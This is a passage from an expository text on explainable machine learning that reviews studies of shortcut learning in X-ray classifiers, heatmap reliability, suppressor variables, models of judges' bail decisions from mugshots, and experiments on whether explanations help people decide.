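A similar shortcut in a hospital could lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested the networks on X-rays from both systems and from Indiana, using 158,323 images in all. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

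They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on both hospitals, tested on both together | 0.931 |
| Same network, Mount Sinai images only | 0.805 |
| Same network, NIH images only | 0.733 |
| Same network, Indiana images | 0.815 |
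| Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The last row explains much of the first. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets 0.861. The network could easily have done something like this, since a similar network trained to name the hospital correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two.

Zech and colleagues drew class activation maps to find which regions of an image identified it as coming from the NIH. So many of the 49 cells did that individual features, such as the letters marking the left or right side of the body, stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average. An experiment on the training data gave stronger evidence than the heatmaps. When the researchers sampled images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its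 own test images. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance on the pooled test images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

Early COVID-19 detectors had an even worse version of this problem, because developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced such a detector. They used 408 positive images that others had collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The detector's networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, although the Spanish dataset looked much better because its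 positive and negative images came from one region.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources. They also highlighted arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues found the bright diaphragm strange because radiologists don't normally use that region to look for COVID-19, though a layperson might not notice the problem.

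To test whether the networks relied on the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Any swap might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

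DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They measured the half lost in Spain, but the rest of that conclusion is less certain. They point out that some shortcuts, such as a patient's sex or position, could work in both datasets and so inflate the Spanish results too. They show that the networks could detect such things, but not how much of the remaining performance came from them. Their argument is still a good reason to look at heatmaps even when a model does well in a new hospital.

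### Words that reveal the source

Word scores can expose the same kind of problem in text. For example, the word-count classifier of Arras and colleagues treated the name "henry" as evidence for the topic of space because of who happened to write in that newsgroup.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right for 94% of the test posts. The explanation of one correct prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in about 22% of the training posts, and only two of those were about Christianity. The researchers then showed such explanations to people with little knowledge of machine learning and asked them which words to delete. Classifiers retrained without those words did better on a separate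 set of web pages about the two subjects.

Faulty reasons are easier to recognize in text than in images. Anyone can see that "Host" is an odd reason for calling a post atheist, but it may take a radiologist to judge a bright patch in an X-ray. Word scores can still be unreliable. In 2021, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text datasets and found that how well a method revealed them depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. Tan and colleagues used contrastive maps to find which words of a prompt had led a language model to a mistake.

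### Grouping the errors of in-car cameras

In the horse and X-ray cases, models gave correct answers for bad reasons. Engineers also want to know why a model gives wrong answers, and there can be thousands of them in a large test set. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) describes HUDD, a method that groups errors by their heatmaps. HUDD applies LRP to every image the network got wrong and keeps the relevance of the units in each internal layer as well as the relevance of the pixels. It then clusters the images separately for each layer and chooses the layer with the tightest clusters.

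An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they have in common. In a system that detects children left in cars, for example, one cluster might contain child seats with a bag in them. The engineer can judge how dangerous that error is and then collect more such images for retraining, or add another sensor.

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 ways of grouping images by the cause of a network's error, using six networks for tasks such as tracking a driver's gaze and predicting steering angles. To know the true causes, they created the errors themselves by adding sunglasses, masks, blur, darkness and other changes to images the networks had handled correctly. The best method clustered the images using features from a network trained on general photographs, without heatmaps. On average, the best methods produced clusters in which 94.3% of the images shared a cause, and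 they found 96.7% of the causes.

This is a fair reason to try the simpler approach first when the cause of an error is probably visible in the image, as sunglasses and darkness are. That approach would not have helped with the horses, because those predictions were correct and clustering the photographs didn't separate the tagged ones.

### When nothing looks odd

Sensible-looking heatmaps do not prove that a model has no shortcut. The inspected images may not contain the shortcut, the heatmap may not mark it, or the viewer may not recognise it as a problem.

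Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image datasets. In hand X-rays sorted by age group, they added a hospital tag to every image from before puberty. They also used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, and included datasets of knee and dog images. They then compared the maps of models that relied on a shortcut with those of normal models.

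All four heatmap methods could mark the tag in an image when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model ignored it. The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: model ignores tag | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
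| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps of the model that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal than those of the model that used it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily mistake a sound model for a faulty one. None of the methods reliably showed a model's dependence on the blurred background, even to someone who knew what to look for.

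Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. A warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating further. The only group with a median of 2 had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that tests a model for a concept the user names, such as a tag.

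Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity scores used in this work. In a test with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, so a high score may mean very little. They instead tested more directly whether a classifier could tell from a heatmap if the model behind it used a shortcut. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without it. They then trained the classifier on maps from 70 models in each group and tested it on maps from the other 30.

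The classifier was right for 80% of maps when the shortcut was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right even for 84% to 90% of maps from images that lacked the shortcut but belonged to the class it went with. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps contain a lot of information about shortcuts that people often can't see.

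That is encouraging for future tools, but it doesn't help much with the original problem. The classifier was trained on maps from 70 models with exactly the shortcut in question, and a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a single model has no such examples.

Some shortcuts also have no specific location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, differed in sharpness and contrast. A network could measure the contrast in the lungs, and its heatmap would then be bright where a radiologist would look. The map would be faithful, since the network did use those pixels, but it wouldn't show which property of them mattered. The study found the differences without heatmaps, by training classifiers to respond to one property, such as sharpness,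 and checking whether they could separate the positive images from the negative ones. This shows that the data contain a shortcut, although a given model may not use it.

### Confirming a suspicion

A heatmap's suggestion that a model relies on some feature becomes credible once someone edits that feature and sees the prediction change, as with the ships' watermark. The horse and COVID-19 studies both did this.

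A few edited pictures can still be lucky choices. Adebayo and colleagues used a score that covers a whole test set. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the model did not assign to class $j$, added the shortcut to each, and counted how many changed to $j$:

$$\text{shortcut score} = P\big(\text{prediction becomes } j \text{ after adding the shortcut}\big)$$

A model counted as dependent on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. If adding a tag makes a model classify 90 of 100 car pictures as "horse", the model almost certainly relies on the tag, whatever the heatmaps look like. Shortcuts without a location can be tested in the same way, for example by changing the contrast of every image. When an edit isn't possible, the next best option is to retrain the model on rebalanced data, as in the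 pneumonia study.

Developers can also check their data for faults before training a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still describes shortcuts such as patient positioning and text annotations as a major reason so few X-ray models are fit for clinical use. Its software, AutoQC, checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for a person to review.

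## Explaining people and natural processes through a model of them

Researchers learned something about a classifier from the copyright tag, but nothing about horses or the people who had labelled the photographs. In other studies, scientists train a model to imitate something that is hard to inspect directly, such as a judge's decisions or the binding of a protein to DNA, and then explain the model to learn about the judge or the protein.

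### Judgement as an unseen function

Blandfort and colleagues offer a general framework for such studies. They represent a way of judging as a function from inputs to meanings:

$$f_b: I_b \to M_b$$

The judge is $b$, $I_b$ is the set of inputs $b$ can judge, and $M_b$ is the set of possible judgements. For someone who labels tweets as sarcastic or not, $I_b$ is a set of tweets and $M_b$ contains the two labels. The judge can also be a group of people, a computer model, or the same person in a different mood.

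Researchers cannot directly observe $f_b$, the function that maps inputs to an annotator's judgements. They have only a list of inputs and the annotator's judgements of them, $(d_0, f_b(d_0)), \dots, (d_n, f_b(d_n))$. They train a model $g$ on this list until $g(d)$ usually equals $f_b(d)$, then draw heatmaps of $g$. If the heatmap for a sarcastic tweet highlights the word "great", they take this as a hint about what the annotator noticed.

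The framework also covers natural processes, with a molecule as the input, for example, and one of its measured properties as the "meaning".

Heatmaps could also be used to compare people. If annotators A and B labelled the same tweets, with 1 for sarcastic and 0 for not, one can train a model on the difference $f_A(d) - f_B(d)$. Its heatmaps would show which words are associated with A seeing sarcasm where B sees none. Training a separate model for each annotator and comparing their heatmaps is simpler, but the maps may look too similar to reveal the difference. One could also train a single model that receives both the tweet and the annotator's identity. When Blandfort and colleagues wrote their survey, people often used such models for prediction but rarely for analysis.

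### From the model to the person

To learn about a person from heatmaps of a model, one has to accept three premises:

1. The model predicts the person's decisions well.
2. The heatmap is faithful to the model.
3. The model uses the same features as the person.

Accuracy on new cases supports the claim about prediction, and deletion tests and similar checks give some support to the claim about faithfulness. Neither shows that the model and the person use the same features. Blandfort and colleagues say it is generally unclear which properties of a person's judgement carry over to a model trained on it, and they knew of no extensive study of the question.

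The horse photographs show that the argument can fail badly. The Fisher vector classifier predicted people's labels well, and its heatmaps correctly showed that it relied on a copyright tag, but the annotators clearly didn't recognise horses that way. We notice the mistake only because we already know how people recognise horses. We usually have no such knowledge of how a judge decides or how a protein behaves.

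### Same predictions, different reasons

Blandfort and colleagues use a made-up table of one user's reactions to six images. The table is small enough to show exactly how two models can agree on all the data and still need different explanations.

| Image | Nudity | Humour | Explosions | User likes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
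| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose model A predicts "like" if an image has no humour, or if it has explosions but no nudity. Model B predicts "like" for images with nudity unless they have humour, and for images without nudity only if they have explosions. Both models are right about all six images.

Image 4 contains only nudity. If we remove it, model A still predicts "like" but model B switches to "dislike". The removal effect of nudity is 0 in model A and 1 in model B, and each map is perfectly faithful to its model. Every image in the table has at least one of the three features, so no analysis of these data can show whether nudity mattered to the user. Someone would have to show the user an image with none of the features.

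Large datasets have the same problem in a milder form, because features tend to occur together. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, note that when two predictors are highly correlated, the weight can move from one to the other between training samples while the predictions hardly change. If defendants with untidy hair usually have untidy beards, a model could rely on the hair although the judge looks only at the beard. Training several models on different samples may expose this. But if they all rely on the hair, that may just be because a network can detect it more easily than the beard.

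Adversarial examples are another reason for doubt. The invisible changes that made the network label a panda a "busby" would not alter anyone's opinion of the picture, so the network must respond to something that people don't, although it learned from labels that people provided. Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that such images are very rare unless someone makes them on purpose. This is reassuring about the model's ordinary predictions, but less so about its gradients, which people follow to make adversarial images. The problem is especially serious for sensitivity maps because they are computed from those gradients.

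Blandfort and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. Researchers can use a simpler model that lacks the capacity to pick up complex noise. They can also split the task into steps that people can check, for instance by first detecting a "cute baby" or a "scary dog" in a picture and then predicting the picture's mood from those detections. Or they can remove parts of the input that the person is known not to use and check that the model still works. These remedies make it harder for the model to predict in a different way from the person, but even a linear model with two inputs can mislead.

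### A noise channel with a large weight

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists that a model can give a large weight to a measurement that has nothing to do with what it predicts. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain the problem with two inputs. Here is their example with numbers filled in:

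$$x_1 = s + 2n, \qquad x_2 = 0.5\,n, \qquad y = s$$

The model has to predict $y$, which equals the signal $s$. The noise $n$ is independent of $s$. The input $x_2$ contains only noise, so it is useless for predicting $y$ on its own. But the best model is

$$x_1 - 4x_2 = s + 2n - 2n = s$$

which predicts $y$ perfectly and gives the noise channel four times the weight of the other input. If $s$ and $n$ vary equally, $x_1$ alone explains only 20% of the variation in $y$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it helps the model to cancel noise in another input.

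Suppose that $s$ and $n$ are both 1, so that $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 0.5$ and the model outputs 1. The usual scores are:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | −4 |
| Contribution, measured from zero | 3 | −2 |
| Removal effect, replacing with zero | 3 | −2 |

All three are faithful, since the model depends on $x_2$. It is an error to take the map as evidence that $x_2$ and $y$ are related.

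Wilming and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a substance in the blood indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that the model uses sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Restricting the model to a few inputs wouldn't necessarily help, because the model may need a suppressor such as sex to be accurate.

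### Taking the noise out of the map

Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models, the activation pattern. It measures how much each input varies together with the model's output. If $w$ holds the weights and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^{T}x)}$$

If $s$ and $n$ both have a variance of 1, the output also has a variance of 1, and the calculation for the example is

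$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This correction gives the noise channel a value of zero. Neuroscientists use it too. For example, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to linear models that decode speech from brain activity, to find out which areas of the cortex contributed. The paper's maps average the absolute values over all the models, so they show where the activity was informative but not in which direction it changed.

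An activation pattern describes a whole dataset, not a single prediction. It also gives a score to any input that varies with the output, including inputs that the model ignores. In 2017, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks and single predictions with PatternAttribution. For each unit, the method estimates the pattern $a$ from the training data and uses it to separate the unit's input into signal and noise. It then applies deep Taylor decomposition with the noise as the root point, so that only the signal receives relevance. For a linear unit with output $y$, input $i$ gets $w_i a_i y$. In the example, $x_1$ gets $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$ and $x_2$ gets $-4 \times 0 \times 1 = 0$. These scores add up to the output, and an input with a weight of zero gets a score of zero.

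However, the corrected map describes the model less accurately. Setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 3, but the corrected map leaves $x_2$ blank. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor breaks needs the uncorrected map.

Wilming and colleagues argue that a heatmap method should count a feature as important only if the feature is statistically related to the target. This makes sense for someone studying the disease, but it can mislead someone studying the doctor. An experienced doctor may also mentally subtract the normal level for the patient's sex. The doctor would then be using sex, although sex by itself doesn't help predict the diagnosis. We can't determine from the statistics of the data whether only the model uses such a suppressor or the person does too.

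Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, criticise a real study for a related mistake. Its researchers trained a model to distinguish young adults who had been maltreated as children from those who had not. From the model's weights, they concluded that maltreatment is associated with specific differences in the surface area and thickness of several brain regions. But the model's inputs also included the participants' socioeconomic status, cognitive functioning, psychiatric symptoms, age, gender and scanning site. Winter and colleagues object that one therefore cannot learn anything from the weights about the unique association between brain structure and maltreatment. They think the results are probably due to the well-known links between maltreatment and the clinical variables. A brain measurement in such a model could even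 get its weight by correcting for noise in another variable, as $x_2$ does.

### Brain signals, molecules and proteins

Scientists can sometimes check a model-based explanation against independent knowledge. For example, the gradient maps for epoxides in steroids agreed with what toxicologists had reported decades earlier. The maps that prediction difference analysis produced for brain scans of people with HIV had no such support. The survey by Blandfort and colleagues cites three further cases, and the available checks differ a lot in strength.

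In 2016, Irene Sturm and colleagues trained a neural network to classify short EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used LRP to score each data point of a single recording. The network was about as accurate as an established linear method, and its heatmaps resembled that method's scalp maps. The resemblance is encouraging, but both methods learned from the same kind of recordings, so both could have picked up the same irrelevant signal, such as muscle activity. Agreement with known patterns also can't confirm a new one, which is what a scientist would most like to find.

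Chemists are better placed to check a model's explanations. In 2017, Kristof Schütt and colleagues trained a network to predict the energies of molecules from their atoms and the distances between them, with errors of around 1 kilocalorie per mole. They then used the network to map how the energy would respond to an extra atom at different places around a molecule, and to rank ring-shaped molecules by stability. The energies in the training data came from quantum-mechanical calculations, so anyone who doubts an explanation can alter the molecule, repeat the calculation and see whether the energy changes as the model predicts.

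Protein binding to DNA and RNA can also be tested directly. In 2015, Babak Alipanahi and colleagues published DeepBind, a set of networks that predict how strongly a given protein will bind to a genetic sequence. Its "mutation maps" show how changing each letter of the sequence would alter the predicted binding. These are removal maps, but they avoid the usual problem of unrealistic inputs because replacing one letter with another always gives a possible sequence. The networks also beat earlier methods when the researchers trained them on test-tube experiments and tested them on data from living cells. A network that had only learned the quirks of the laboratory equipment would probably have failed that test. This doesn't prove that every bright letter in a map matters to the protein, but a biologist can check by synthesising the altered sequence and measuring how strongly the protein binds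 to it.

### Why judges jail some defendants

Economists have begun to use models of human decisions in a similar way. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang predicted people's moves in simple strategic games. Their algorithm was more accurate than the leading economic models, so they examined the games where it was right and the economic model was wrong, which narrowed the search to what the existing theory had missed.

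Ludwig and Mullainathan studied a judge's decision with much higher stakes, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the United States, a judge decides this within a day or two of the arrest. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. They collected data on 51,751 arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and trained a convolutional network to predict the judge's decision from the mugshot alone. They used 22,696 arrests for training and report their main results on 9,604 arrests of other people. Judges jailed 23.3% of the people in this second group.

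The network's AUC was 0.625, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the defendant's age, gender, criminal record and current charge raised it to 0.780. The face therefore accounted for 45% of the improvement over guessing:

$$\frac{0.625 - 0.5}{0.780 - 0.5} \approx 0.45$$

The predictions were weak in absolute terms. The mugshot explained about 3% of the variation in the decisions, and all the data together explained 11%. An explanation of this network can account for at most a small, predictable part of what judges do. That part still matters, because detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

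Most of the pattern the network found in the mugshots was new. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people to rate the mugshots for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and to guess whom a judge would jail. These ratings and guesses, together with age, gender and race, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

### Morphed faces instead of heatmaps

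Ludwig and Mullainathan considered using heatmaps to find out what else the network used, but rejected them. They tried a gradient map on a network that estimates a defendant's age, since everyone knows what age looks like. Age affects nearly every part of a face, and the map highlighted nearly everything. They also object that a map doesn't show how a feature would have to change. For example, a map that highlights a cat's whiskers doesn't show whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog.

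The age test is weak evidence against heatmaps in general, because the paper shows only one gradient map of one face, and another method might have given a more selective map. The question about the whiskers is harder, and even a signed contribution map would not answer it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan instead changed the face itself. Starting from a synthetic mugshot, they followed the gradient to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. Doing this pixel by pixel soon produces images that no longer look like faces, so they trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial mugshots and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each artificial face corresponds to a list of numbers, and changing these numbers instead of the pixels kept the faces realistic. In one example, the predicted chance of detention ranged from 13% to 41% for what looks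 like nearly the same man. The method can only reveal features that the generator can produce.

The researchers paid people online to interpret the pairs of faces rather than doing it themselves, because they might have seen their own ideas in the pictures, as people do with inkblots. Anyone who interprets a heatmap runs the same risk. The researchers first checked the procedure on age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

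They then showed each of 54 people 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention, asked which defendant would go to jail, and told them the right answer after each guess. Accuracy started close to 50% and reached 67% after 30 pairs. With real mugshots, it had been 51.4%. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the defendant was.

To find a second feature, the researchers built a new training set in which every jailed defendant had a released counterpart with the same grooming score. Grooming could no longer help the network, so the new pairs of faces had to differ in some other way. This time, about 22% of the comments described a wide or full face, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call "heavy-faced".

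### Checking the result on people

The findings so far concerned the network. Ludwig and Mullainathan next had other people rate the real mugshots for both features and compared the ratings with the judges' decisions. The quarter of defendants with the best grooming had a detention rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the quarter with the worst. The rate for the quarter with the heaviest faces was 7 percentage points lower than for the quarter with the least heavy faces.

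The evidence is stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. Adjusting for the other feature, demographics, the psychological ratings and people's guesses hardly changed the link between heavy faces and release, but it reduced the link between grooming and release by about half and left it only borderline significant. Together, the two features explained 0.6% of the variation in the decisions.

The researchers also asked 15 people at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Nobody mentioned the defendant's appearance, apart from race. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. In 360 forecasts, these practitioners predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the network did. They apparently used different information, since combining their forecasts with the network's explained about twice as much variation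 as either alone. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the network detected something experienced observers don't usually put into words.

These associations do not show that judges respond to grooming or to heavy faces. The judges read police reports and heard statements in court that the network had no access to, and a defendant's appearance might correlate with something in them. The associations remained after the researchers adjusted for drug arrests and for ratings of how poor or mentally ill the defendants looked.

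They also ran an experiment in which online participants played the judge and chose which of two defendants to detain. The researchers randomly assigned criminal records to the faces and randomly altered the faces to look more or less well-groomed or heavy. Participants were more likely to detain defendants who had worse records, looked less well-groomed or looked less heavy-faced. Grooming had as large an effect as moving a defendant 4 percentile points in the ranking of predicted rearrest risk, and a heavy face had as large an effect as moving a defendant 6 points. So these features can influence laypeople who decide from a photograph and a short record, though real judges may behave differently.

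### When a model can stand in for its target

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that when scientists can't understand a phenomenon through a machine-learning model, the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that the model's complexity matters less. The suppressor example supports this view. The model $x_1 - 4x_2$ is completely transparent but still misleads anyone who doesn't know how the inputs arose, and a more faithful heatmap would not have helped them.

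Timo Freiesleben and colleagues proposed a more statistical approach in 2024. The researcher starts with a precise question about the phenomenon and checks whether it could be answered from the data in principle. The researcher then chooses an explanation method that estimates the answer, and reports how uncertain the estimate is. In the suppressor example, the answer to "Is $x_2$ related to $y$?" is no, but the answer to "Does $x_2$ help to predict $y$ once we know $x_1$?" is yes. For the user with six images, a researcher following this approach would find, before drawing a heatmap, that the data can't show whether nudity mattered in image 4.

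This makes the inference from model to data much safer. But a question about what a person uses is a question about causes, and as Blandfort and colleagues point out, one can generally verify causal assumptions only by controlling the conditions in an experiment. The claim that a model and a person use the same features therefore becomes more credible as it passes the following checks:

- The model still predicts well in a new setting, where accidental correlations are likely to differ.
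- Models of different designs, trained on different samples, point to the same feature.
- People can name the feature, measure it without the model, and find that it predicts the original decisions.
- Changing the feature, with everything else held constant, changes what the person or process does.

DeepBind passed the first check by predicting binding in living cells, and laboratories can carry out the last check by altering sequences. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 arrests until a journal had accepted their paper. Their main findings held up on these arrests, but all the arrests came from the same county. Their findings passed the third check for both features, though less clearly for grooming. For the last check, they have only the experiment with laypeople. They suggest studying real hearings, for example by changing defendants' grooming before they appear in court or varying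 the size of the screen on which a judge sees them.

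## Helping people who decide with a model's output

The judges in Mecklenburg County decided without seeing a network's predictions. In many other settings, a model makes a prediction and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might see "pneumonia, 80%" next to an X-ray, with a heatmap that marks part of the left lung. The map is meant to help the radiologist accept the prediction when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

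Studies of this hope have measured four different things:

- whether people like the maps
- whether people trust the model more and follow it more often
- whether people can predict what the model will do
- whether people make better decisions

Heatmaps help people who decide with a model's output only if those people make better decisions. Their satisfaction with the explanation, their trust in the model and their ability to predict its output can all improve without better decisions. People can like a heatmap that gives them no information. Extra trust helps only if it goes mostly to correct predictions. Someone who knows exactly how a model will label an X-ray may still not know whether the label is right.

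### What an explanation can be worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. In one example, a doctor must decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy always scores something in between, say 0.5.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Someone who knows nothing else should never do a biopsy and will score 0.5 on average. Suppose also that a perfect reading of the X-rays would divide the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. Doing a biopsy only in the first group scores $(0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6$. Real doctors might divide the patients less well, into equal groups with rates of 60% and 20%, and score 0.55. Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

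- The theoretic value is the best possible score with the X-ray minus the best possible score without it, here $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$.
- The human-complementary value is the best possible score with the X-ray minus the best score one could get from the doctors' own decisions, here $0.6 - 0.55 = 0.05$. This is the room for improvement.
- The behavioural value is the doctors' actual score with the explanation minus their score without it, which takes an experiment to measure. If heatmaps raised the score from 0.55 to 0.56, it would be 0.01.

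Guo and colleagues also prove that a heatmap can't help an ideal decision-maker, one who knows how every possible X-ray relates to the disease. A program computes the map from the input and the prediction, which this decision-maker already has, so the map adds no information about the patient. No doctor knows this much, so a heatmap can still help a doctor by highlighting something visible that the doctor would have missed.

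The measure is most useful before an experiment. If people already use nearly everything in the input, no explanation can help them much. The estimates are rough for images, because calculating them requires sorting the images into a few groups. In a test with real hospital data, the theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of the score without any information. However, a program inferred the doctors' decisions in that test from written radiology reports, so they were not observed directly.

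### Good, faulty and random maps

Most of the controlled experiments date from 2018 to 2021. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people online to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most participants also saw the prediction of a network that was about as accurate as people are. Some saw a heatmap as well, which was one of three kinds: one made with integrated gradients from that network, one made from a faulty network that had learned to use the brightness of the background, or one drawn at random around the edge of the picture. The predictions always came from the good network, so only the maps differed.

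| What participants saw | Average error (years) | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 | |
| The same, with a map of the good network | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with a map of the faulty network | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's predictions helped, but the heatmaps made no significant difference. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few months. Introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, without any heatmap, also reduced the error to 8.0 years.

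People's ratings are weak evidence of a map's quality, because even random blobs that avoided the face scored 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand.

Faulty maps also didn't significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the predictions. Some participants noticed the problem, and one described the maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others saw that the maps were poor but followed the predictions because the ages seemed about right. That was sensible, since the predictions came from a good network. More worryingly, faulty maps didn't significantly reduce trust in the inaccurate predictions either.

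### Following a better model

The best-known positive result comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people do no better than chance. A linear classifier got 87% right. The heatmaps coloured the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier but did not show which label each word supported.

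| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and predicted label | 61.9% |
| Review, predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, predicted label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap added more than ten percentage points to the accuracy people reached with the label alone. But it may have done so just by persuading people to follow the model. Suppose a person adopts the model's label for a share $t$ of the reviews, without regard to whether it is right, and judges the rest alone. If the model's accuracy is $m$ and the person's is $h$, their combined accuracy is

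$$t\,m + (1 - t)\,h$$

With $m = 0.87$ and $h = 0.51$, increasing $t$ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises accuracy from 62% to 73%, almost exactly the observed gain, even if nobody understands the highlighted words.

Two other results fit this account. Participants who saw the heatmap did not follow correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones. Highlighting random words also made people follow the model more. They agreed with it 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the real heatmap. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the real heatmap improved accuracy by 0.10 and the random one by 0.07. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which words were highlighted, although Lai and Tan note that the real heatmap raised agreement significantly more.

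According to the formula, more trust can't help when the person and the model are equally good. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested that situation with 1,626 people, using beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions on which a language model was about as accurate as people. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words behind each prediction. For the admission questions, people wrote short arguments instead, because no program could produce good ones.

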